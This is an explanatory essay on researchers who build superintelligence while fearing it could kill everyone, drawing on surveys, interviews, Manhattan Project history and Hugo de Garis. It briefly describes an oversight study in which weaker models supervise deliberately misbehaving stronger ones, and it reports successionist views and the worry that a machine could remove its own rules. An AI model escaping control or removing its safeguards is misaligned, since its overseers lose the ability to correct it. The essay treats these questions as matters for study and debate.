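# The moral conflict of researchers who build superintelligence while believing it could destroy humanity

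## What the conflict is and who feels it

Some people continue to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) while believing that it could do enormous good but could also end humanity. McGreevy (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* that Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

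Many people in the industry have signed a milder statement of the same view. In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short appeal to the US government. More than 1,100 staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed by 28 July, according to Stan (2026) in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and the count later reached 1,386. The signatories write that AI could help bring "a dramatically better future", but they also see "a real risk" that it advances "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, remarked with some bewilderment that most people who sign such statements then go back to building more powerful AI.

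Superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, so it would include a world in which everyone survives and is well cared for but machines are permanently in control. A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Capabilities researchers make AI systems better at tasks such as writing software or running experiments without help. Safety researchers try to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of their work is alignment, which means making the systems do what people intend.

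### Three beliefs held together

The conflict consists of three beliefs that one person holds at the same time:

1. This work could benefit everyone.
2. This work could kill everyone.
3. I am helping to bring it about.

These beliefs are logically consistent. A surgeon can believe that the operation she is performing may cure her patient or kill him, and still be untroubled. The conflict comes from a further belief, which most people share in some form, that nobody may risk other people's lives without their consent. The surgeon meets that condition because her patient signed a consent form. Axios illustrated the point in *Behind the Curtain* by asking readers whether they would build an aeroplane and let others board it if the chance of disaster were one in ten, or one in five.

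So to escape the conflict, a person has to give up one of the beliefs, reinterpret it, or find an exception to the rule against gambling.

A researcher who gives up hope of benefit still faces the danger and still contributes to it, but has lost the only respectable reason for accepting either. Resigning ends the researcher's help only from that day on, since the code and ideas stay with the company. A capabilities researcher who moves to safety research can still say "I am helping", but now means helping to make AI less dangerous. *Pacing the Frontier* asks for the technical and governance tools to slow AI development deliberately, arguing that no company or country can realistically slow down alone. Its signatories keep all three beliefs and try to change the circumstances that make them true. Their request is a step toward capability restraint, meaning coordinated and enforced limits on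 how powerful an AI anyone may build, but it doesn't yet call for a slowdown.

Then there is the option of denying the danger. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, puts the chance of catastrophe below 0.01%, in the list of estimates that *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives. Someone who believes this may be right or wrong, but is not torn, and it would be a mistake to read hidden anguish into such a person's career. (A strict accountant might object that one chance in ten thousand of killing eight billion people still comes to 800,000 expected deaths. Few people reason about their jobs this way. At 10% the same sum gives 800 million, and there the shrug gets harder.)

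Another group seems untroubled. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), written after an October 2026 meeting of the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, describes academic AI researchers who expect machines to surpass people at every cognitive task soon enough, but who otherwise seem to live as before. Expecting to be overtaken is different from expecting to be killed, but the example is still a reason not to assume how researchers feel from what they predict.

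### How common the beliefs are

More than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development, Sandle (2026) reported in November in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. But this is a view about policy, and a person can hold it out of concern for jobs or elections without expecting anyone to die.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, March 2026) is the largest recent study of researchers' fears about AI. The team emailed 99,516 people who had written papers on AI and analysed 4,260 completed questionnaires, about 4% of those invited. They ran the survey in June and July 2024, so the answers predate two years of very fast progress. 87% of the researchers thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks or that the two balanced. Only 9% thought the risks were greater,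 compared with 28% of the British public in an earlier poll. Nearly all researchers in the field seem to believe that this work could benefit everyone, or at least a great many people.

The belief that AI could kill everyone looks much rarer in the same study. When respondents were asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and answered in their own words, just 3% named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and lost jobs. Another 4% named alignment and control. One respondent wrote, "I am not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself", but worried about how people would deploy much stupider systems for their own gain.

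The 3% figure shows that extinction was not at the front of most researchers' minds in 2024. O'Donovan and colleagues take it as a corrective to talk of extinction, but it is a weaker one than they suggest. Respondents were asked for only one worry, and a sensible person may well name a harm that is already happening over one that has a 5% chance of happening later.

The widely quoted 5% estimate comes from a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in 2023. AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading journals and conferences, and 2,778 replied. One version of the question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who got this wording gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before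 and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because some respondents gave very large numbers. Other versions of the question produced medians of 5% or 10%, as AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains. The survey is now dated, but in November 2026 *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still used its answers as the benchmark for expert opinion.

The survey has long had critics. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, read the questions and declined to take part, arguing that their framing itself promotes the idea of an existential threat, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The results could also be skewed if worried researchers were more likely to respond. AI Impacts reasonably replies that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had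 given little or no thought to the social effects of superhuman machines also gave a median of 5%.

That reply defends the number but makes it somewhat weaker evidence of moral conflict. The lowest option on the scale of prior thought was described as "I can't remember thinking about this". Someone who can't remember thinking about a subject and then types "5" is making an honest guess, and it would be odd to call that guess a moral burden.

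The nearest thing to a count of people who hold both the hope and the fear comes from a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, summarised by O'Donovan and colleagues. Bao and colleagues classed 40.9% of the scientists as ambivalent, meaning that they saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21.2% of the public. "High risks" needn't mean extinction, so this is an upper limit at best.

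None of these questions covers the remaining belief, "I am helping to bring it about". A respondent who works on crop yields, for example, can put the chance of extinction at 10% and feel no responsibility for it. In the study by O'Donovan and colleagues, 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations. Surveying staff at the frontier labs about all three beliefs, and about what they think they owe to everyone else, could settle the matter.

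Leaders of those labs have described the danger themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that things go catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Both remarks appear in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, wrote when he joined its board in September 2026 that if people build superintelligence without better alignment, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it", as quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

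Outsiders often dismiss such statements as marketing that advertises how powerful the product is. The writer Jasmine Sun gives a subtler reason for doubt. Executives need to hire researchers, many of whom care about safety, so they have a reason to sound concerned whether or not they are. Sun has also asked researchers in private, which is a more promising way to find out how far to trust the public statements.

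### What lab researchers told Jasmine Sun

Sun lives in San Francisco and writes about the people who build frontier AI. She described her interviews with them in a June 2026 episode of the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. In hour-long, off-the-record conversations, she asked frontier-lab researchers, both friends and strangers, for their broad views on AI and how hopeful or gloomy they were. She routinely asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs at school and doesn't think about AI much. Almost all of them said they had no idea.

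Sun found it "not an uncommon belief" at the labs that AI has something like a 10% chance of killing everybody. She says she probably wouldn't build something like that herself, so she asked the researchers why they did, and whether it felt dissonant.

Researchers who speak anonymously don't have to please an employer, and can admit to motives that would look terrible in a newspaper, so Sun's interviews are a good guide to the range of reasons people give. They are weak evidence of how common each reason is, because Sun did not draw a sample or give a tally, some of the interviewees were her friends, and nobody else can check what they said. When she voices a typical answer on the podcast, she is condensing many conversations in her own words. And the reason someone gives a sympathetic listener after the fact may not be the reason they took the job.

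Sun thinks the most common answer was about the benefits. People who gave it acknowledged the harms and risks but said that if we get this right, disease will end, goods will cost next to nothing, and people will live as long as they like without having to do degrading work. She believes many of them sincerely find this vision inspiring. This is the benefit argument, that what superintelligence would give people is worth the risk. Anyone who relies on it keeps all three beliefs but makes an exception to the rule against gambling with other people's lives, reasoning that the prize is large enough and that everyone shares in it.

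The next answer disturbed her more. Many researchers treat the path of technology as fixed, so that somebody is going to build superintelligence and the only open question is who. As Sun puts it, "If I don't do it, they're going to do it." This leads easily to the replaceability argument, in which researchers admit they are helping but say their help changes little, because someone else would do the work if they didn't.

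Others start from the same premise and draw a more flattering conclusion. If Anthropic left the race, its competitors would stay in, so a worried person at Anthropic may think it better to stay and make the product safer. Applied to whole companies, this is the race argument that others will build superintelligence anyway and less carefully, so careful people should build it first. On this view, helping to build it is a form of protection. Sun describes people often making this argument together with the replaceability argument, even though one depends on careful people mattering a great deal and the other on the individual mattering very little.

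Money is another motive. A researcher who thinks the disruption is coming regardless may decide, in Sun's phrase, "I might as well get my bag". People in San Francisco talk about a "permanent underclass", the mass of people who failed to get shares in an AI company in time and will have no economic leverage once machines do the work. Sun acknowledges that the phrase is partly an edgy joke, but she has met many young workers who chose a lab job because of the fear behind it. A friend doing a doctorate at Berkeley told her that about half of the friend's cohort had decided to graduate early to go to the labs.

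Wanting a stake gives people a strong reason to find the other arguments convincing, but it isn't an argument that the work is right, and as far as one can tell, nobody offered it to Sun as one. It leaves all three beliefs unchanged.

The last answer, and the strangest, is that humans may well lose control of AI but that this would not be a catastrophe. At a conference workshop full of people worried about humanity's future, one man told Sun that he was more worried about another outcome: "what if the monkeys are still running the show?" By "monkeys" he meant humans. Another influential person said he was more interested in what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to humans next year. Sun calls such views niche, and she heard them in casual talk with prominent people in the AI world, so they are weak evidence of what ordinary lab employees think. A full-blown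 version, successionism, is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity.

Sun argues that what these researchers tell a journalist matters because there are so few of them. Companies have offered pay packages of around $100 million to lure individual researchers from competitors. From this she infers that the private convictions of a small group can decide what gets built and who gets to buy it.

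### Guilt, agent-regret, complicity and dilemma

The podcast's host, Zershaaneh Qureshi, had asked Sun at the start whether these researchers feel guilty. Sun answered with what they believe and how they justify it, which is different from whether they feel guilty. Much of the confusion about this subject comes from treating several moral ideas as one.

Guilt is the painful feeling of having done wrong, but it doesn't always match what a person has done. People who survive an accident that killed others often feel guilty though they did nothing wrong, and many people who have done something dreadful feel none.

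Agent-regret is the British philosopher Bernard Williams's term for the particular regret people feel about harm they caused, even if they were not at fault. Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no carelessness of his own. The driver will feel something that a bystander, however horrified, will not, and we would think less of him if he didn't. The comparison with AI researchers is imperfect because the driver had no idea that a child would step into the road, while a researcher who has written down a 10% chance of catastrophe knows about the risk. If the catastrophe came, the researcher would find it much harder than the driver to defend the claim "I was not at fault."

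Agent-regret also fits this case poorly because it is a response to a past harm, and this harm has not happened. If it does happen, there may be nobody left to regret it. Guilt doesn't require a past harm, because imposing a risk can itself be wrong. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still done something he shouldn't have. So a researcher can coherently feel guilty today for risking a disaster, even if it never comes. Whether that guilt would be deserved depends on whether the risk was wrong to impose, which is what the benefit, replaceability and race arguments are about.

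Complicity is responsibility for a wrong that one helps others commit, such as a getaway driver's responsibility for a robbery. It is probably the most fitting of these ideas, since thousands of people each contribute a piece of a superintelligence and someone else decides what to do with it. On most accounts, how complicit a helper is depends on how much the help mattered and how much the helper knew. Safety researchers aren't automatically exempt. Sun observed on the 80,000 Hours podcast that unaligned models are very hard to sell, so someone who aligns a model also helps the company sell it and pay for the next one.

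A moral dilemma, in the strict sense, is a situation in which every available option is wrong, though in everyday speech the word covers any painful choice. If the race argument is correct, a careful researcher who resigns leaves everyone's safety to less careful people, while one who stays helps to build something that may kill everyone. That is arguably a true dilemma. If the argument is incorrect and resigning would make the world a little safer, a researcher who stays for the salary and brilliant colleagues does not face a dilemma in the strict sense, though the decision may still be very hard.

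## The Manhattan Project: a risk to the world, and one scientist who left

Like AI researchers, physicists on the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs, wondered whether their work might kill everyone. In 1942 they worried that one explosion might set fire to the air or the sea, but they calculated that it would not and went ahead. Joseph Rotblat, another physicist on the project, had joined to stop Hitler from using an atomic bomb, and he left at the end of 1944 because it turned out that Hitler did not have one.

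### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

The first atomic bombs worked by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. The worry was about fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy, as they do in the sun. Fusion needs enormous heat, which a fission bomb would supply. If nuclei in the nearby air fused, they might heat the next layer enough to fuse as well, and so on around the planet.

Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set The World On Fire* (2023) credits the physicist Edward Teller with raising the idea, in 1942, that a nuclear bomb could set the world on fire. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) recounts that in July of that year Teller, Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and other theorists met at Berkeley to discuss how to start fusion deliberately to make a much bigger bomb. J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be director of the Los Alamos laboratory, took the danger seriously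 enough to travel to see Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. Compton drove him to a lake where they could talk in secret, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, which draws on Compton's later account.

Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the fullest surviving calculation as Los Alamos report LA-602 in August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity, the first test of an atomic bomb. It essentially compares how fast heated air produces energy with how fast it loses it. The fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air produces energy faster than it loses it.

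The three physicists picked the most dangerous reaction, a collision between two nitrogen nuclei, since oxygen and argon are more stable. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they deliberately overestimated the danger. They assumed that any two nuclei that touched would react, and that every reaction would release as much energy as the worst plausible one. They then calculated how much energy would be lost as radiation from hot electrons. Air is so transparent that most of this radiation escapes without heating anything. Even under the pessimistic assumptions, the losses were larger than the gains at every temperature.

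At around 100 billion degrees, losses were only about 1.6 times gains. But no bomb then in prospect could heat enough air to that temperature. Fast particles escape a small ball of air before they hit anything, so the ball would need a radius of at least 57 metres. By the report's figures, even if all the bomb material fissioned and no energy was wasted, heating that much air would take more than a thousand tonnes of material, compared with about six kilograms of plutonium in the Trinity bomb.

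Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concluded that it was "unreasonable to expect" the reaction to spread, but they stopped short of calling it impossible. They wrote that some "less simple mode of burning" might still sustain itself, and that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might do worldwide damage through shock and radioactive contamination. They wanted further work because the argument was complicated and rested on few measurements. Teller had already told his colleague Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, when the physicists were extrapolating further from known facts.

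Roger Batzel, director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, reported in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (1975) that physicists had by then measured the nitrogen reaction. His staff simulated a 375-megaton explosion, thousands of times larger than any wartime bomb, with reaction rates set far above the measured ones. In the simulation, the air stopped reacting after adding less than 2.5% to the explosion's energy. Batzel called igniting the atmosphere "completely impossible".

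The people who went ahead with the July 1945 test were right that it would not ignite the atmosphere. Whether they were entitled to take the risk is a separate question, because they had the argument but lacked most of the measurements. The Nobel laureate physicist Percy Bridgman made this complaint before the underwater bomb tests of 1946, writing that to an outsider the case for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked very weak. Because the Manhattan Project was secret, nobody could have asked the rest of the world for its consent.

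### Three in a million

Compton is supposed to have set a limit on the risk he would accept. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with him in *The American Weekly*, and Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes it at length. Compton told Buck that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. Buck wrote, in her own words, that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than about three in a million. She added that the calculated chance was slightly lower, so the work continued.

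This story is probably not quite true. Buck was reporting a conversation some fourteen years after the test. LA-602 contains no odds. It calculates a ratio of energy lost to energy gained, which could not have produced the figure "three in a million". When the radiation physicist Horace Dudley revived the figure in 1975, Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, replied that there had never been any such probability and that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

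In an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Bethe (1946) called public concern that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere "very well taken". But by his own account he was not worried at Trinity. In an interview with the journalist John Horgan, which appears in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he said it had never occurred to him that the bomb would set the atmosphere on fire.

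The number has also changed as people have repeated it. An addendum to Horgan's interview gives one in three million, about a ninth of Buck's figure, and a 2025 paper on AI gives three in 100,000, ten times Buck's figure. Compton may well have had some limit in mind, but it is hard to believe that anyone calculated a probability and checked it against that limit.

Even as a legend, Compton's limit of three in a million is a useful comparison for Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% for AI, which Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, describes as personal. A 10% risk is about 33,000 times that limit, or about 3,300 or 300,000 times the limit in the other two versions of Compton's number. By his own account, Compton was weighing the risk against a Nazi victory, so a belief that little was at stake can't explain his strict limit.

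The two figures are different kinds of estimate, though. Three in a million, if anyone ever meant it seriously, reflected ignorance about whether nitrogen in the air can sustain a chain reaction, which better measurements could settle. The 10% doesn't come from an equation, and the risk depends on what people build, how well alignment works, what governments do, and the work of the person making the estimate. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who puts the risk at 10–20%, as saying that people who offer such figures are "just giving you their gut feeling".

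A gut feeling about the risk shouldn't be ignored, because it can be too low as easily as too high. The gap between these estimates and Compton's limit is also so wide that precision hardly matters. If Hubinger's figure is a hundred times too high, the risk is still more than 300 times the limit. Even LeCun's ceiling of 0.01% is 33 times the limit. A researcher who estimates 10% and keeps building needs a reason other than the estimate's uncertainty to reject Compton's standard.

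Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), whose co-authors include the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, propose calculating the probability that superintelligence escapes human control instead of guessing it. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, they name this probability the "Compton constant". They note that American regulators already set numerical limits on other risks, such as fewer than one fatality per 100,000 hours for aircraft and less than one chance in 10,000 per year of damage to a reactor's core. But they do not propose a limit for AI, and they call the Compton story "apocryphal".

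The researchers' own results are far from providing a usable constant. They had weaker AI models try to supervise stronger ones in four simple games. They estimate that, with a large gap in ability, supervision would succeed between 9.4% and 51.7% of the time, depending on the game. The researchers stress that these are games, and the models misbehaved only because they were instructed to.

The worry at Trinity was about a single explosion, whereas AI companies keep building new systems. If each new generation has the same independent chance *p* of permanently escaping control, the chance that people are still in control after *n* generations is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 10%, that falls below one half at the seventh generation. With *p* at three in a million, it takes about 231,000 generations. Nobody knows whether the risk repeats like this, but a company that accepts a 10% risk per model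 should at least say how many models it plans to build.

### Why Rotblat left

Rotblat, a Polish physicist, worked out in February 1939 that fission might make a bomb possible. He recalled in the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat* that he tried to put the idea out of his mind because he thought scientists should not make weapons of mass destruction. But much of the early work on fission had been done in Germany, and he feared that German scientists would not have the same scruples. After Germany overran Poland, he decided to work on a bomb. He reasoned that Britain and its allies could stop Hitler from using one only by threatening to retaliate in kind, an argument he said helped him to "still my conscience".

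He reached Los Alamos early in 1944 and almost at once began to doubt that he should be there. He could see that even the enormous American effort still had far to go, and Germany, which was losing the war, was unlikely to be ahead. But he couldn't rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut, so he stayed, unhappily.

In March, General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the project, shocked Rotblat by remarking at dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Thousands of Russians were dying every day in the fight against Germany, and Rotblat felt that this was a betrayal of an ally. He tells the story in *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*. He stayed on the project for another nine months, and in e-mails that The New York Review of Books described after his death in 2005, he said that the remark was not what finally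 made him leave.

Late in 1944, an American mission called Alsos, which was investigating Germany's progress on nuclear weapons, entered Strasbourg and found evidence that Germany had no large-scale bomb project. Rotblat learned this from James Chadwick, the head of the British team, and it led him to ask to leave the Manhattan Project.

The security officers then produced a thick file that portrayed Rotblat as a Soviet spy. He showed that much of it was invented, and the chief of intelligence conceded that it was worthless, but still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody at Los Alamos why he was really leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944 and took up medical physics. He spent much of the rest of his life campaigning against nuclear weapons, for which he received the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

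### Why the others stayed

Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because of Germany. When he asked why they did not leave too, they most often cited scientific curiosity. They wanted to see whether the calculations were correct, and thought that the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others believed that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared for their careers if they said so. Rotblat wrote that the scientists who gave these reasons were a minority with a social conscience, and that most scientists were content to let other people decide how their work was used.

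This is one man's account, written forty years later, and his own choice looks better if the others had poor reasons. The argument about Japan deserves more respect than he gives it, because the Pacific war was terrible and someone could sincerely decide that a bomb begun against Germany was justified against Japan. But it is troubling that the new reason replaced the old one without anyone having to stop work to consider it.

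Oppenheimer's account of the scientists' motives overlaps with Rotblat's to a surprising degree. In November 1945, shortly after resigning as director, he spoke to the scientists of Los Alamos about why they had built the bomb, in a speech published as *Farewell, Los Alamos*. He began with the fear that the enemy would get the bomb first, and admitted that this "wore off a little" once victory was certain. He then cited curiosity and a sense of adventure. Some people had thought that the world ought to learn what was possible and face it. Others had felt that the United States was the country where developing atomic weapons was least likely to end in disaster. Oppenheimer said he believed all of these reasons and had probably given them all himself.

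But Oppenheimer thought none of these was the real reason the scientists had built the bomb. He called the work "an organic necessity" and said, "If you are a scientist, you cannot stop such a thing." Scientists, he said, believe it is good to find out how the world works and to give mankind as much power over it as possible.

The speech is probably an honest description of how it felt, but it is a poor defence. Rotblat was a scientist and he did stop. A German physicist building a bomb for Hitler could have given the same speech. The part about power also fits superintelligence badly, because the fear there is that mankind will hand its power to something else.

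Oppenheimer recognized other people's excuses more readily than his own. Some colleagues were already saying that the true importance of atomic energy lay in its peaceful benefits. He was sure the benefits would come, but he called this talk an attempt to "wiggle out" of the crisis the weapons had created.

Robert Wilson, who led the experimental research division at Los Alamos, was harder on himself. He clearly had scruples, since he organised a meeting during the project about what the bomb would mean for civilisation, but he stayed. Decades later, in the documentary *The Day After Trinity*, he said he would like to think that he would have walked away when Germany was defeated, and that he could not understand why he hadn't. He said people weren't considering leaving at the time, and he knew of nobody who had left.

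Rotblat had left the project more than four months before Germany surrendered, but security officers had ordered him to keep his reason to himself. Wilson therefore never had Rotblat's example to consider, and it is impossible to know whether he would have followed it.

### A justification that can expire

Rotblat's justification for being at Los Alamos was that Germany might be building a bomb. When Alsos found that it wasn't, he no longer had that reason to be there. No discovery about Germany or anywhere else would count against Oppenheimer's "organic necessity," so it gives very little guidance to a person who accepts it as a reason.

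In AI, the nearest equivalent to the fear of a German bomb is the fear of less careful rivals, which underlies the race argument. In 1944 there was one feared rival, and when its army retreated, American investigators could inspect its laboratories. Today several companies in the United States and China are building frontier AI, and each can cite the others as its reason to continue. If one dropped out, the rest would have as much reason as before. For this justification to end as Rotblat's did, all the serious rivals would have to stop, and outsiders would have to be able to confirm it. *Pacing the Frontier* asks for tools for a slowdown, and these would have to include a way to check that rivals had slowed down too, as the Alsos mission checked on the German bomb project.

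The argument also assumes that the careful company really is more careful, and an employee can more easily notice if this stops being true. If the company starts skipping the same precautions as its competitors, its staff lose their special reason for being in the race, even though the race continues. Other justifications can also stop applying. A person who works on superintelligence for the sake of medical cures would lose that reason if safer, narrower systems could deliver the cures about as fast. A safety researcher would lose theirs if the company stopped acting on what safety research finds.

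Researchers would be sensible to write down such conditions when they take the job, before they have a salary and colleagues to lose. Even that might not be enough. Rotblat had an unusually clear condition and strong scruples, but he still stayed for most of a year after he began to doubt, because he could not be certain that the Germans had no shortcut. Forty years later, he asked whether scientists had learned enough to avoid repeating the mistake and wrote, "I am not sure even about myself."

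## Hugo de Garis: warning against the machines he wanted to build

Hugo de Garis, an Australian computer scientist, spent about twenty years trying to build artificial brains while warning publicly that later versions might exterminate humanity. Security officers had ordered Rotblat to keep quiet about why he stopped work on the bomb, but de Garis was free to speak.

De Garis bred networks of simulated brain cells instead of designing them. His computer generated random strings of ones and zeros, and each string set the strengths of the connections in one small network. The computer then tested the networks on a task, such as making a pair of stick legs walk. It copied the strings that produced the best walking, with small random changes, and threw away the rest. After many rounds, the legs walked quite well. Nobody had designed the winning network, so nobody fully understood it. De Garis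 concluded that people could never be sure how a much larger one would behave.

The neural networks de Garis evolved for his doctorate had 16 neurons each. By February 2001, his team in Brussels was starting to build an artificial brain with nearly 100 million neurons, about a thousandth as many as a human has, according to *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (de Garis, 2001).

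De Garis was already worried in 1989, when he compared AI researchers with the nuclear physicists of the 1930s, few of whom thought hard about what a chain reaction would mean for everyone else. He called the choice of whether to build machines beyond human control a moral dilemma. He thought a worldwide ban might be necessary, but wondered whether it should last forever, since one could argue that humanity has a duty to begin the next phase of evolution.

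### Artilects, Cosmists and Terrans

De Garis (2001) set out his full argument in *The Artilect War*, a manuscript that became a book in 2005. An "artilect", short for artificial intellect, is a machine trillions of trillions of times more intelligent than a human, far beyond what most people mean by superintelligence. "Cosmists" want to build artilects and accept the risk that they will wipe us out. "Terrans" think nobody should ever take that risk.

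De Garis expected the two camps to go to war in the second half of this century. Terrans would rather kill a few million Cosmists than endanger billions of people, and they would have to strike before the first artilects existed, because afterwards they would lose. Cosmists would foresee this and arm themselves in advance. He predicted billions of deaths, or "gigadeath", and wrote that he lay awake looking for a realistic way to avoid it. In the manuscript he lists eight happier endings and rejects each as improbable. He asked readers to contact him if they thought of a better one.

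De Garis's predicted death toll has a flimsy basis. In *The Artilect War*, a later conference paper with the same title as the book, he plotted about 1 million deaths in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50–100 million in the Second, and simply extended the line. No war since 1945 has come near that line. His reasoning about why each side would want to strike first is more interesting, but it depends on large numbers of people caring enough about the question to kill for it.

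De Garis often asked audiences to vote on whether humanity should build artilects, his term for godlike machines, despite the risk of extermination. He had expected about 10% to say yes, but usually about half did. People who attend a lecture on such machines don't represent humanity as a whole, and raising a hand doesn't commit them to anything. Still, the result is surprising, and it may show how easily people accept the risk of extinction when they are only discussing it.

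### "Part of the problem"

When asked which camp he belonged to, de Garis said he belonged to both. He felt "a terrible burden of responsibility" because, he said, "I am part of the problem". He wanted people to remember him as the "father of the artificial brain", but certainly not as the "father of gigadeaths". The prospect of mass killing was real to him because the Nazis had murdered his second wife's mother at Auschwitz.

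His main reason for continuing was close to religious. He wrote in the manuscript that the thought of building godlike creatures filled him with awe and had "a hypnotic pull" on him. He also expected the machines of the next few decades to do the boring and dangerous work and make everyone richer. He warned the public because he believed that specialists see what is coming long before other people do, and that he had a moral duty to speak while there was still time. He described himself as publicly Terran and privately Cosmist.

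His argument for both building and warning has four steps:

1. Artilects would have enormous value, far more than human beings have.
2. Building them might mean the end of humanity.
3. Humanity should therefore get to choose, so people who see the danger early must warn everyone else.
4. Research can go on in the meantime, because dangerous machines are decades away and the earlier ones will be useful.

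### Testing the argument

De Garis supports his claim about value with a story. An alien visits Earth three billion years ago, when bacteria are the only living things, and alters their DNA so that nothing more complex can ever evolve, which means there will be no animals, people or Beethoven's Ninth. Most readers will feel this is a terrible loss, even though complex life harmed the bacteria it ate. De Garis thinks that refusing to build artilects would be the same kind of loss, and that we aren't intelligent enough even to imagine their equivalent of the Ninth.

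It's a good story, but it doesn't support his argument as strongly as he needs. The alien rules out complex life for ever, whereas people could lift a ban on artilects once they knew how to build them safely. Someone can also agree that a universe without Beethoven would be much poorer without agreeing that it would be right to kill billions of people to get him. De Garis calls the decision not to build artilects "a kind of 'deicide'", or god-killing, but an unbuilt artilect, unlike the people who might die, doesn't exist to be killed.

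In the 2001 article, he also puts a number on this value, writing that one artilect would be "worth" a trillion trillion trillion human beings. The number looks very much like the article's estimate of how much more intelligent artilects could be, which he reached by comparing how many bits per second a machine and a brain could process. He offers no separate argument that worth rises with processing speed, and that would be a strange thing to believe. In the conference paper, he noted that the best supercomputers were close to the brain's rate, at about 10^16 bits per second, but were "far from being intelligent by human standards". If worth followed speed, one of those supercomputers would have been worth about as much as a person.

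His claim about danger holds up better. De Garis admits that the chance of artilects deciding to exterminate us "may be remote", but argues that nobody can rule it out. He points out that we swat mosquitoes without a thought, although each one is more intricate than anything an engineer has made. He doesn't trust built-in rules of good behaviour, because random changes could alter the circuits that contained them, and a clever enough machine could remove them. Much of this worry still applies, because today's developers train their models instead of designing them piece by piece, even though they don't breed them as he did.

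The choice that humanity is supposed to make has two problems. In the conference paper, de Garis has the Terrans object that Cosmists are "supremely selfish" because they risk the lives of people who want no part in the project. A vote doesn't obviously answer this objection, since it is hard to see how 51% of an audience could have the right to gamble with the lives of the other 49%. De Garis also didn't believe that humanity could easily refuse. He thought that economic and military pressure would probably make artilects inevitable, that only something like a police state could stop the research, and that a few hundred dedicated Cosmists would be enough to complete it. If all that is true, people who are warned still don't have much of a choice.

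His case for continuing the research in the meantime has a similar flaw. He wanted to continue because the next thirty years would bring useful robots. But those robots would also create the enormous industry that, by his account, nobody would later be able to shut down, so each year of harmless progress would make an eventual decision to stop harder to carry out.

In his defence, de Garis was a long way from building an artilect, and he doubted that machines would reach human intelligence within fifty years. His approach also contributed little to the frontier models that worry people today. With nearly 100 million crude artificial neurons in 2001, he could reasonably have said that it was too early to stop, but a researcher at a frontier lab who believes that superintelligence may be only a few years away can't make that argument.

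### Does a warning make up for carrying on?

De Garis's warning could protect people only if it led them to stop the builders, including him, because nobody could stay out of an artilect's reach the way skaters can stay off thin ice. He would have to warn them as forcefully as his beliefs justified and then accept their decision.

De Garis wavered on warning the public. When a reader advised him that too many horror stories might provoke a ban and end his own project, he called this good advice and compared himself to a reed that bends with the wind "so that my work continues". He said that if public opinion became too negative he would "tone down a bit - perhaps". If the warning was meant to let people stop the work, public hostility would be a sign that it was succeeding, and he was proposing to soften it at that point.

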